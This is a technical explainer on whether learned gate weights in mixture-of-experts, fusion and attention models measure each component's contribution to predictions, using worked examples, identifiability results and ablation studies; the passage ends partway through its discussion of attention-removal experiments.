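# Do learned gate weights show which parts of a neural network contribute to its predictions?

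## Gate weights and the claims made from them

A gate weight is a number by which a neural network multiplies the output of one of its parts before adding the parts' outputs together. Many large language models contain gate weights, as do medical classifiers that combine a scan with a set of measurements. The weights are usually positive and sum to one, so they look like percentages, and anyone who has the trained model can print them. Researchers have long used them to judge how much each part contributes to a prediction. This is correct in some networks, but a part's contribution also depends on the size and usefulness of its output.

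### The weighted sum

Suppose a network has $n$ components, where a component is any part whose output enters a weighted combination. For an input $x$, component $i$ computes $f_i(x)$, and the network computes

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(x)\, f_i(x).$$

The numbers $g_i(x)$ are the gate weights, and the gate is the part of the network that produces them. It is typically small, often a single linear layer. It computes a score $s_i$ for each component, which may be any real number, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

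$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}.$$

If three components have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights. Equal scores would give each component a weight of one third. Weights are near-uniform when each of $n$ components has a weight close to $1/n$. Some gates apply the same weights to every input after training, and these are called static weights.

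The sum $y$ adds the weighted terms, each of which is a gate weight multiplied by its component's output. If the three components output 0.2, 3 and 5, the weighted terms are 0.133, 0.734 and 0.450, and $y$ is 1.317. The first component has the largest weight but the smallest term. In most real networks the outputs are long vectors, and $y$ is an intermediate result that further layers turn into a prediction.

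The design began with *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues. They gave the same input to several small "expert" networks and to a gating network with a softmax output, and tested whether the system could distinguish four vowels using two acoustic measurements from 75 speakers. They called the gate weight the "proportional contribution" of an expert to the combined output. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three experts ended up with weights of effectively zero on every case. Jacobs and colleagues wrote that one of these experts "made no significant contribution to the final mixture". This follows from arithmetic, because an expert with a weight of zero adds nothing to the combined output. Later papers also use "contribution" for weights of 0.3 or 0.6, but arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a weight of that size measures how much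 the expert contributes.

Jacobs and colleagues also warned in their 1991 paper that if training compares the blended output with the right answer, each expert learns to cancel the error the others leave, so its output can be interpreted only together with theirs. They preferred an error function that required each expert to produce the whole answer by itself. Mixture-of-experts layers in current language models are trained on the blended output, so the warning applies to them.

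### Where gate weights occur

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the components are called experts and the gate is called the router. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built such layers with up to thousands of experts and limited the computation with top-k selection. The router keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to minus infinity, so the softmax gives those experts a weight of exactly zero and the network need not run them. With $k = 2$ in the example above, the first two components would get 0.731 and 0.269, and the third would not run. The router selects experts separately for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists current models of this kind: Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, and GPT-OSS-20B runs 4 of 32. The K3 model, discussed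 in *GC-MoE K3* (2026), uses a sigmoid score (a number between 0 and 1) instead of a softmax. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts by this score plus a correction specific to each expert, then computes the weights from the scores without the correction. An expert can therefore be selected because of its correction and still receive a small weight. Two more experts run on every token regardless of what the router selects.

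Fusion networks combine different types of input, or different views of one input, and each component is a branch that processes one of them. In *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion*, Arevalo, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues (2017) predicted a film's genres from its poster and plot summary. Their gate computes a number $z$ between 0 and 1, multiplies the image features by $z$ and the text features by $1-z$, and adds the two. A sigmoid gate over two components is a softmax gate with one score fixed at zero. The Alzheimer's model in *MRC-GAT* (2026) uses a softmax over three kinds of patient data, including MRI, and its gate exactly matches the general equation.

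The components can also be the layers of a single network. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) took a pretrained language model with three layers of representation for each word. For each new task, they learned one softmax-normalised weight per layer and a factor that scales the weighted sum. These weights are static, so every word in the task gets the same mixture of layers. Peters and colleagues noticed that the layers' activations follow different distributions, and in some cases normalising each layer before weighting it improved results. Without this normalisation, two layers with equal weights may contribute very different amounts to the sum.

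In architecture search, the automated design of networks, the weighted components are operations such as convolutions and pooling. In *DARTS*, Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) placed a softmax-weighted mixture of candidate operations on each connection of a small network and trained the mixing weights by gradient descent. They called an operation's weight its "strength", kept only the strongest operations and trained the resulting network from scratch. They left one candidate, a "zero" operation that outputs nothing, out of the ranking. Part of their reason was that increasing its weight only shrinks the sum, and a later normalisation step undoes the shrinkage, so the weight can grow without affecting the final classification.

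### Two claims about the weights

One form of the inference is that a larger weight means a larger contribution. Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023) write in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* that the weights "determine how much an expert contributes" to a prediction. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) uses static layer weights to estimate what each layer of a language model contributes to a grammatical task. *VARAN* (2025) reports a similar reading of speech models, in which larger weights on early and middle layers indicate their importance for recognising speakers. *Gated Multimodal Learning for Interpretable Property Energy Performance Prediction* (2026) offers the weights on tabular, text and spatial data for "modality contribution analysis", although its network concatenates the weighted branches instead of adding them.

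*Semantic Context-aware mOdality fUsion Transformer (SCOUT)* (2026) describes a model that writes pathology reports from tissue slides. The model's average gate "contributions" are about 0.5 to 0.6 for small patches of tissue, 0.25 to 0.31 for diagnostic concepts and 0.14 to 0.22 for the slide as a whole. The paper cautions against taking such values as causal explanations of individual predictions, but still calls the patches the dominant representation.

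Some evidence also supports the claim. Arevalo and colleagues built an artificial task in which a hidden random switch determined which of two inputs was informative in each case and which was noise. The trained gate had a correlation of 1 with the switch, which it had never received as an input. The result is impressive, but exactly one input was useful in each case, so the gate could improve predictions by excluding the other. The evidence from films is less clear. The gate favoured the plot for most genres and the poster for Animation and Family, and Arevalo and colleagues took this to agree with the scores of models given only one input. The scores do agree for Animation (0.61 for the poster and 0.43 for the plot, where 1 is perfect), but in their own table the plot scored slightly higher for Family, 0.50 to 0.46.

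The other form of the inference is that balanced weights mean every component is used. It arose from a problem in training. Shazeer and colleagues observed that a router tends to settle on the same few experts, which then learn faster and are selected even more. They defined the "importance" of an expert as the sum of its gate weights over a batch and added a penalty for unequal importance to the training loss. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that a gate with five experts used only three of them to classify handwritten digits. They measured utilisation by the entropy of the average gate weights and took a higher value to mean better utilisation. With five experts, this entropy is zero when one expert receives all the weight and reaches its maximum, about 1.61, when the averages are equal. Papers on fusion networks use the same reasoning. For example, *Bi-Bimodal Modality Fusion for Correlation-Controlled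 Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2021) infers from comparable weights that its network depends similarly on both inputs.

An expert with an average weight of one fifth is "used" in the sense that the gate sends it inputs, but that weight does not show whether the predictions would be worse without it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues themselves objected that the importance penalty brings in all the available experts even when the task does not require them.

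### Three meanings of contribution

Part of the trouble is that "contribution" can mean how much a part produces, how much output falls when that part is removed, or how much output falls once the rest has adjusted to the removal. Suppose a café sells 100 coffees on a normal morning, of which Ana makes 70, Ben makes 28 and the owner makes 2. When Ana is ill, Ben works faster and the café still sells 90. When the owner stays at home with the only key, the café sells nothing. After he has a second key cut and the staff rearrange their shifts, it sells 100 coffees without him.

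A component's contribution can reasonably mean three things. The weighted term is the component's output multiplied by its gate weight. The removal effect is the change in a trained model's prediction, loss or accuracy when the component is removed. The retraining effect is the change in performance when the model is trained again without the component. The gate weight is not itself any of these quantities, and at best it predicts one of them. An engineer who wants to cut a component from a finished model needs the removal effect, while a hospital deciding whether to keep collecting some type of data needs the retraining effect.

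The usual experiment for measuring a removal effect is ablation. In its simplest form, the experimenter sets one component's output to zero, keeps the network's parameters unchanged, runs the same input again and compares the results. In the example with three components, ablating the one with weight 0.665 lowers $y$ from 1.317 to 1.184, while ablating the one with weight 0.245 lowers it to 0.583. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) applies ablation to experts in language models and records the change in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. If that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 without the expert, the loss rises by 0.69. Other versions of ablation replace the output with an average or with its value from another input instead of zero, and the choice can change the measured effect. A companion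 experiment, gate replacement, tests whether the particular weights matter, rather than whether a component does, by keeping all the components and substituting other weights, such as equal ones, random ones or the training-set mean.

### Where a wrong reading does harm

Mixture-of-experts models take a lot of memory to store. Yoon and colleagues report that Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one token. Engineers would like to delete experts that contribute little. Engmann and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which is to rank the experts by a statistic such as how often the router picks them or how much weight it gives them, remove the lowest-ranked, and train the model further to recover lost performance. If the statistic does not track the effect of removing an expert, the ranking may be no better than choosing experts at random.

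Auditors face the same problem with reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during its training. A reward model might add separate scores for helpfulness, accuracy and safety using fixed weights, with a weight of 0.5 for safety. If nearly every answer gets the same safety score, the safety term adds nearly the same amount to each total and hardly affects how the answers rank.

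In one published medical model, the branch with most of the gate weight predicted poorly on its own. In *Radiomics—Foundation Fusion for Interpretable RCC Classification*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fusion network to distinguish clear cell kidney cancer from other types on CT scans. One branch takes radiomics features, which are predefined measurements of a tumour's shape, intensity and texture, and the other takes an image representation from a pretrained network. The average gate weight was 0.12 on the image branch and 0.88 on the radiomics branch, and Liang and colleagues concluded that the model worked in a "radiomics-dominant regime". They also ran each branch alone through the trained model and measured the AUC, on which guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The radiomics branch alone reached 52.9%, hardly better than guessing, compared with 60.4% for the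 image branch alone and 82.7% for the full model.

Models trained from the start on one type of input reverse the order again, with 74.4% for radiomics and 63.2% for the image. That comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of retraining, since the radiomics model was a different kind of classifier. The test set was also small (the 95% interval for the full model runs from 70.7% to 92.2%), so the gap between 52.9% and 60.4% could be chance. The fall from 82.7% to 52.9% is much harder to attribute to chance, and Liang and colleagues concluded from it that the classifier needed both branches together. The gate also computes its weights from the radiomics branch only, so the image representation plays no part in setting its own weight. A clinician would be wrong to take the weight of 0.12 to mean that the model could predict well without the image.

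## What the equations allow a gate weight to say

A gate weight is one factor in a product, and many pairs of factors give the same product. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions with very different gate weights, even if each has only two components.

### A useful component with a weight of 0.1

Suppose a network sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. Component 1 outputs the vector $(4, 0)$ for an input of class A and $(-4, 0)$ for an input of class B. Component 2 outputs $(0, 3)$ for every input. Each has a static weight of 0.5, so the sum is

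$$y = 0.5\,(\pm 4,\, 0) + 0.5\,(0,\, 3) = (\pm 2,\; 1.5).$$

The network then applies a linear readout, which multiplies each coordinate of $y$ by a fixed number and adds the results to give a logit. Here the fixed numbers are $w = (1, 0)$, so the logit is 2 for class A and −2 for class B. The network predicts A when the logit is positive and B when it is negative.

Component 2 has the same gate weight as component 1 but adds nothing to this decision, because its weighted term is $(0, 1.5)$ and the readout multiplies the second coordinate by zero. If component 2 is removed, the logit is still 2 or −2, but if component 1 is removed, the logit is 0 for every input and the network's predictions are no better than chance.

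Now multiply the outputs of component 1 by 5 and those of component 2 by 5/9, and set the weights to 0.1 and 0.9:

$$0.1\,(\pm 20,\, 0) + 0.9\,\left(0,\, \tfrac{5}{3}\right) = (\pm 2,\; 1.5).$$

The two networks give the same output for any given input, but component 1, the only useful component, now has a weight of 0.1. Someone who read the weights as contributions would credit it with half of the prediction in the first network and a tenth in the second.

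The same exchange works for any number of components. We can replace static weights $g_i$ with any other positive weights $h_i$ that sum to one by multiplying the output of component $i$ by $g_i/h_i$, because $h_i \cdot (g_i/h_i) f_i = g_i f_i$. Components often end in a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a bias. Multiplying the matrix and the bias by $g_i/h_i$ rescales the component's output without changing the network's design.

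One objection is that training picks one of these networks, perhaps for a good reason. If the training targets are logits of exactly 2 and −2, both networks have zero error, so the error alone does not move the weights in either. But many training procedures also penalise large parameters. If the penalty is the sum of the squares of the components' output sizes, it is $4^2 + 3^2 = 25$ for the network with equal weights and $20^2 + (5/3)^2 \approx 403$ for the other. With the weighted terms held fixed, this penalty is smallest when each weight is proportional to the size of its term raised to the power 2/3, which gives weights of about 0.55 and 0.45.

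With enough further training, the penalty would also shrink component 2, whose output does not reduce the error, and its weight would fall. A penalty can therefore make weights reflect usefulness. How closely they do so depends on the penalty's strength, which parameters it covers and how long training lasts, none of which can be determined from the weights.

### Direction, constant outputs and cancellation

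A linear readout divides the logit into one number for each component:

$$w \cdot y = \sum_i g_i\,(w \cdot f_i) = \sum_i g_i\, \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert f_i \rVert \cos\theta_i,$$

where $\lVert f_i \rVert$ is the length of the component's output and $\theta_i$ is the angle between that output and $w$. The length of $w$ is the same for all components, so components can differ in weight, output size and direction. The rescaling above exchanged weight for output size.

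Component 2 contributes nothing, whatever its gate weight, because its output is at a right angle to $w$ and $\cos\theta_2$ is therefore zero. Such a component can still carry information. If component 2 output $(0, 3)$ for class A and $(0, -3)$ for class B, a new classifier trained on that output alone would make no errors, but the existing network would still not use it. Directions without effect are common when a long vector feeds a few logits. With $d$ coordinates and $K$ logits, at least $d - K$ dimensions have no effect on any logit. If a softmax turns the logits into probabilities, a direction that raises all the logits equally doesn't change the probabilities. In a deep network the later layers are nonlinear, so the directions without effect can differ from one input to the next.

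A component's output can also lie along the readout direction without helping to distinguish the inputs. If component 2 outputs $(6, 0)$ for every input and both weights are again 0.5, it adds 3 to every logit. A readout bias of −3 then brings the logits back to 2 and −2. Component 2's contribution is larger in size than component 1's, which is 2 or −2, but it is a constant that the bias cancels.

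Here the component's contribution depends on which of the three meanings is used. The weighted term is large, and so is the removal effect, because setting the component's output to zero makes the logits −1 and −5, so the network always predicts B. The retraining effect is zero, because a network trained without the component can learn a bias of zero. Finding out whether a component helps distinguish inputs requires measuring how much $g_i\,(w \cdot f_i)$ varies across inputs.

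If the gate depends on the input, a network can produce useful answers even when its components' outputs are constant. Suppose component 1 always outputs $(4, 0)$ and component 2 always outputs $(-4, 0)$. The gate gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25 for inputs from class A, and 0.25 and 0.75 for inputs from class B. The first logit is again 2 for class A and −2 for class B. All the information about the class comes from the gate, so crediting either component with recognising the class would be misleading.

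The components' contributions can also partly cancel. Let both weights be 0.5, and let component 1 output $(14, 0)$ for class A and $(6, 0)$ for class B, while component 2 always outputs $(-10, 3)$. The weighted sum is again $(\pm 2, 1.5)$. For an input of class A, component 1 contributes 7 to the logit and component 2 contributes −5, which are 350% and −250% of the net logit. Softmax weights are always positive, so they cannot show that a component counts against the answer. The cancellation can be arbitrarily large, because adding a vector to one weighted term and subtracting it from another leaves the sum unchanged.

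Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured cancellation in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The components were single feed-forward units and attention channels, which have no gate. Oskin wrote their combined effect on the predicted token's logit as an exact sum of positive and negative contributions. In a twelve-layer model built like GPT-2 small, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of twenty times the net. For example, contributions of 21 for the token and 20 against it leave a net of 1. Across eighteen models, the median was seven times the net.

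The ratio affects any statement about shares. Oskin counted how many of the twelve-layer model's 46,080 components were needed to reach 90% of a prediction, changing only the total used as the denominator. The median count over 115 predictions was 53 when the total was the net contribution, 11,974 when it was the sum of the positive contributions, and 23,971 when it was the sum of the absolute values of all contributions.

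Even signed contributions overestimated the effect of removing components. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 and 64 components with the largest contributions, the logit fell by only 42%, 50% and 47%, respectively, of the sum of those contributions, because the remaining components then computed something different. These figures make it unsafe to assume that the parts of a transformer mostly push its output in the same direction, although they do not measure cancellation between experts.

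### Gates that depend on the input

In a mixture-of-experts layer the weights change from token to token, and the exchange between weight and output size is no longer exact. Choose a positive number $c_i$ for each component and add $\ln c_i$ to its gate score $s_i$. Since $e^{s_i + \ln c_i} = c_i e^{s_i}$, the new weights are

$$g_i'(x) = \frac{c_i\, g_i(x)}{S(x)}, \qquad S(x) = \sum_j c_j\, g_j(x).$$

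If each output is also divided by its $c_i$, the new sum is

$$\sum_i g_i'(x)\,\frac{f_i(x)}{c_i} = \frac{1}{S(x)} \sum_i g_i(x)\, f_i(x) = \frac{y(x)}{S(x)}.$$

The sum keeps its direction, and its length changes by the factor $1/S(x)$. If the gate has a bias for each component, adding $\ln c_i$ to that bias is enough.

The earlier rescaling corresponds to $c_1 = 0.2$ and $c_2 = 1.8$. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, $S = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1$, which is why the outputs matched exactly. If the gate gives another input weights of 0.8 and 0.2, then $S = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52$. The new weights are 0.31 and 0.69, and the sum is 1.92 times as long as before. A readout without a bias still gives the same class, because dividing a logit by a positive number cannot change its sign. But the logit is further from zero, so the predicted class gets a higher probability.

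The factor matters little when the weights hardly vary. If component 1's weight stays between 0.45 and 0.55 for all inputs, then $S$ stays between 0.92 and 1.08, and the rescaling changes the length of the output by less than 9%. The same rescaling moves component 1's weight from about a half to about a tenth. Near-uniform weights from an input-dependent gate are therefore almost as easy to exchange for output size as static weights.

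A later normalisation layer can remove the factor $1/S(x)$. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the vector by $1/S(x)$ multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by the same amount, so the result does not change, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This requires the normalisation to act on $y$ alone. Many transformers first add $y$ to a running state $h$ from earlier layers. The next normalisation then receives $h + y/S(x)$, which is generally not a multiple of $h + y$, so the factor still affects the output.

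Batch normalisation instead computes a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate over a batch of inputs, so it can remove a factor that all the inputs share but not one that varies between them. Static weights, such as those in DARTS, give every input the same factor. Liu and colleagues called the strength of the zero operation in DARTS "underdetermined" because of batch normalisation. For example, raising the zero operation's weight from 0.2 to 0.9 makes the sum of the other operations on that connection one eighth as large without changing their proportions.

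The remark holds only when everything that enters the normalisation shrinks together. A node in DARTS adds up the results of several connections, so raising the zero weight on just one of them changes the mixture. The zero operation also still affects the ranking it is left out of, because Liu and colleagues included it in the softmax denominator when they calculated each strength. A large zero weight therefore lowers the strength of every other operation on its connection, and these strengths are then compared with those on other connections.

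### When the outputs determine the weights

A model is identifiable if any two parameter settings that give the same outputs for all inputs differ only in harmless ways, such as the order of the components. Tran, Bui and colleagues proved a result of this kind for layers that add up expert outputs with softmax weights, in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025). If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same experts and the same gate, except that the experts may be in a different order and all the gate's scores may be shifted by the same amount, which doesn't change the gate weights.

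The proof assumes that no two experts compute the same function and that the differences between the gate's parameter vectors are all distinct. With two experts there is only one difference, so the condition as printed holds even when that difference is zero and the gate is static. The worked example would then contradict the theorem, so the theorem must also assume that a two-expert gate depends on the input. With that correction, the theorem agrees with the calculation above that the factor $1/S(x)$ changes the layer's output.

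Tran and colleagues proved a similar theorem for top-k selection with $k$ of at least 2, under stronger conditions. It determines each expert's output only on inputs for which the router selects that expert. They left out $k = 1$, where the softmax is applied to a single score and always gives the selected expert a weight of 1, so the weight cannot be used to rank anything.

These theorems concern the layer's full output $y$, but a prediction may depend on only part of $y$, so an identifiable weight may not measure a component's contribution to the prediction. In the worked example, an input-dependent gate would make the weight of component 2 identifiable from $y$, but component 2 would still have no effect on the logit.

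The theorems also rely on limits to what an expert can compute. If component $i$ could output $S(x) f_i(x)/c_i$, it would cancel the factor exactly. The experts in the proof can't do this, because they are ReLU networks, which compute functions made of flat pieces, and $S(x)$ is a ratio of exponentials. But a large enough ReLU network can approximate the required function arbitrarily closely over any bounded range of inputs, so two layers can have very different gate weights and almost the same outputs.

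Nguyen, Ho and Rinaldo (2024), in *On Least Square Estimation in Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts*, assumed that a mixture of experts had generated the data and asked how fast a fitted model's predictions and parameters approach the true ones as the number of examples $n$ grows. The error in the predictions shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$. For experts built from common nonlinear functions such as the sigmoid, the error in the experts' parameters also shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, or as $n^{-1/4}$ where several fitted experts approximate the same true expert.

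If one of these experts has a constant output, or if all the experts are linear, the error in the experts shrinks more slowly than any power of $n$, and possibly only as $1/\log n$. Going from one million examples to 100 million would reduce an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ to a tenth of its size, but an error proportional to $1/\log n$ only to three quarters. A model can therefore predict well long before its parameters are right. With linear experts, a small change in how the gate responds to the input can have nearly the same effect as a small change in an expert's slope, so it is hard to tell the two apart from the data.

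The proof of the faster rates requires different experts to be linearly independent, so one expert can't be a multiple of another. The same restriction appears in *Sigmoid Gating is More Sample Efficient than Softmax Gating* (2024), which proves that a sum with sigmoid gate weights determines its parameters, so even adding the same amount to every score changes the sum. Experts that end in an ordinary linear layer don't meet this requirement, because doubling the layer's parameters gives a different expert with twice the output.

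### Mixtures of probability distributions

Gate weights have a firmer meaning when each component outputs a complete probability distribution and the network mixes the distributions:

$$p(t \mid x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, p_i(t \mid x),$$

where $t$ is the outcome, for example a class. The probabilities in each $p_i$ are never negative and sum to one. If someone multiplied them by 5 they would sum to 5 and would no longer be a distribution, so rescaling is impossible. Component $i$ supplies exactly $g_i$ of the total probability. *Mixture of Experts with Entropic Regularization for Data Classification* accordingly defines the gate weight as the probability of an expert given the input. The error function that Jacobs and colleagues preferred in 1991 belongs to this family. The mixture-of-experts layers in current language models do not, because they add feature vectors of any length.

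A component can be uninformative even when its output cannot be rescaled to offset a change in its gate weight. Suppose a network with two components chooses between two classes. Component 1 has a weight of 0.1 and always gives the correct class a probability of 1, while component 2 has a weight of 0.9 and always gives each class 0.5. The mixture gives the correct class a probability of 0.55, so the network is always right, entirely because of the component with the smaller weight.

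The weights may not be unique either. Scannell, Ek and Richards (2021) point out in *Identifiable Mixtures of Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Experts* that different components and weights can generate the same distribution. For instance, equal weights on the class probabilities $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ give $(0.7, 0.3)$, as do weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$.

Identifiability results rule out such alternatives by restricting the components and using many inputs. The argument in *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) starts from one fixed input, where a mixture of experts is an ordinary mixture. If the components are normal distributions with different means or variances, the shape of the mixture generally determines the components and their weights, apart from their order. The argument must then show that the order stays the same across inputs.

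Jiang and Tanner proved a general theorem in 1999. *Robust mixture of experts modeling using the t distribution* (2017) gives its three main conditions. The model must be irreducible, meaning that no two experts have the same parameters. It must be initialised, meaning that the last component's gate parameters are zero, so the scores cannot all be shifted together. It must also be ordered, meaning that a rule fixes which expert comes first. The theorem also requires a technical condition on the family of experts, which authors check for each new family, as *Shifted asymmetric Laplace mixtures of experts* (2026) does for a skewed distribution.

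*A finite mixture model approach to regression under covariate misclassification* (2016) notes that the inputs must also fill a region. Suppose the only input is 0 or 1, and two experts with equal weights each predict a mean that lies on a straight line. If the means are 0 and 1 at input 0, and 2 and 3 at input 1, the lines could run from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3, or from 0 to 3 and from 1 to 2. Data at input 0.5 would distinguish the two pairs, because the first gives means of 1 and 2 there and the second gives 1.5 for both.

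More recent work deals with softmax gates directly. Bariletto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* that if two softmax-gated mixtures of normal distributions give the same distribution of outcomes, they have the same number of experts with the same expert parameters, and their gate parameters differ only by a shared shift. This again requires distinct experts and distinct differences between gate parameters. Nguyen, Akbarian and colleagues (2024) proved identifiability for mixtures of class probabilities in *A General Theory for Softmax Gating Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts*. They also found that estimation can be slower than any power of $n$ when an expert's output does not depend on the input, as with component 2 in the example.

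Even an identifiable gate weight is a prior probability: it describes the components before anyone sees the outcome. Once the outcome is known, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability that component $i$ produced it, which statisticians call the component's responsibility:

$$r_i(x, t) = \frac{g_i(x)\, p_i(t \mid x)}{\sum_j g_j(x)\, p_j(t \mid x)}.$$

A component's gate weight can differ greatly from its responsibility. Suppose there are 100 classes, and component 1, with a gate weight of 0.1, gives the correct class a probability of 1. Component 2, with a weight of 0.9, gives every class 0.01. The mixture gives the correct class $0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109$, so component 1's responsibility is $0.1/0.109$, or about 0.92. If component 1 had put all its probability on a wrong class, its responsibility would be zero, but its gate weight would still be 0.1.

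Training to maximise the probability of the observed outcomes moves each component's gate weight towards its responsibility. The derivative of $\ln p(t \mid x)$ with respect to the score $s_i$ is $r_i - g_i$, so each training example raises the score of a component whose responsibility exceeds its weight. The weight of component 1 in the example would not stay at 0.1 for long. If the gate has a bias for each component and training reaches an optimum without other penalties, the average weight of each component over the training data equals its average responsibility. In a sum of features, the derivative of $y$ with respect to $s_i$ is $g_i(f_i - y)$, which depends on how the component's output differs from the combined output $y$. Setting the average gradient of the loss to zero then gives no such equality.

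### When a weight ranks contributions

A weight of exactly zero excludes a component from the sum whatever its output. If no output is longer than $L$, a small weight also limits the component's effect, because component $i$ can change the logit by at most $g_i \lVert w \rVert L$. A large weight does not guarantee any minimum effect, since the output may be tiny, at a right angle to the readout, or the same for every input.

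For two components that both push the logit upwards, the one with the larger weight contributes more as long as the ratio of the weights exceeds the opposite ratio of the pushes:

$$\frac{g_1}{g_2} > \frac{w \cdot f_2}{w \cdot f_1}.$$

With weights of 0.6 and 0.3, component 1 contributes more unless $w \cdot f_2$ is at least twice $w \cdot f_1$. A component with a much larger weight can therefore contribute more even if its $w \cdot f$ is moderately smaller, but weights of 0.52 and 0.48 are almost no evidence of which component contributes more.

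In a network that adds feature vectors, gate weights rank the components' contributions under the following conditions:

1. The outputs have similar sizes when they reach the weighted sum. Normalising each component's output ensures this only if no learned scale comes between the normalisation and the gate weight.
2. The outputs have similar components along the directions that affect the prediction, with the same sign. This rules out heavy cancellation.
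3. If the claim is about telling inputs apart, the weighted terms change from input to input in proportion to their average weights. A constant term doesn't count, however large it is.
4. If the claim is about removal, the later layers respond almost linearly to the change, and the gate does not share out the missing weight among the remaining components.

The last condition matters because many gates would redistribute the removed component's weight among the others. If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one, removing component $i$ changes the sum by $g_i(f_i - y)/(1 - g_i)$ instead of $g_i f_i$. Removing a component with a weight of 0.8 would then change nothing if its output equals the mixture $y$, because the rescaled sum of the others also equals $y$. In the worked example, removing component 2 in this way doubles the logit to 4 or −4 and leaves every decision unchanged.

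In a mixture of probability distributions, the weights rank the components by how much probability they supply, with no condition on output size. Ranking them by their part in correct predictions also requires the responsibilities. In a network that adds features, checking the conditions requires measuring the outputs $f_i$. With those outputs and a linear readout, one can calculate $g_i\,(w \cdot f_i)$ directly and rank the components by it.

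## Experiments that change attention weights and keep the prediction

The longest debate over whether weights show contributions concerns attention. An attention layer computes the same kind of weighted sum as a gate, but over the tokens of a text instead of experts or branches. In 2019 several groups changed the attention weights of text classifiers and found that the predictions often hardly changed.

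### Attention as a gate over tokens

In these classifiers, an encoder reads a text of $T$ tokens and computes a vector $h_t$ for each token. Each vector corresponds to a component's output. A softmax gives each vector a weight $\alpha_t$ that depends on the text, and a linear layer turns the weighted sum of the vectors into a prediction. Researchers often plot the weights as a heat map over the words and take the darkest words to be the reasons for the prediction.

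Most of the experiments used a BiLSTM encoder, a recurrent network that passes information along the text in both directions. The vector at each word therefore also carries information about other words. Some experiments used simpler encoders that process each word separately.

### New weights on the same vectors

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction. They trained models to classify reviews, news articles and hospital notes, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

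They compared the weights with two other measures. The gradient is how fast the output changes with a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that two rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order.

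With a BiLSTM, the average τ across datasets and classes ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out. With an encoder that processes each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients was much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace conceded that long texts could lower τ because they contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise. But this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and on all but one dataset, gradients agreed with leave-one-out more than attention did.

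Next they kept the vectors $h_t$ fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even where one word had a large weight. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when the sets are identical and has a maximum of about 0.69, when the sets put all their weight on different words.

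The search often found weights almost as different from the originals as possible. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", yet the model's output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either one is misleading. Under this exclusivity argument, a set of weights explains a prediction only if very different weights would not have produced it. The clearest exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. Changing the weights usually changed those predictions, probably because a few words in the note are enough to indicate diabetes.

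The search succeeds largely because many different sets of weights give the same logit. Suppose three words push the logit by 3, 1 and −1 before weighting. Weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 give a logit of 1, and so do weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. With $T$ tokens, the new weights must satisfy two linear equations, one for their sum and one for the logit, which leaves $T - 2$ independent directions in which they can move. The film reviews average 179 tokens, which leaves 177 directions. Unlike the rescaling in the previous section, this requires no change to the components.

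### Removing tokens until the decision changes

Shuffling shows that attention weights can change without changing the prediction, but not whether the tokens with the largest weights matter most. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this by removing tokens at the attention layer. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the final classification layer. Their models sorted questions and reviews into five or ten classes. Some applied attention only to words, and others to words and then to sentences.

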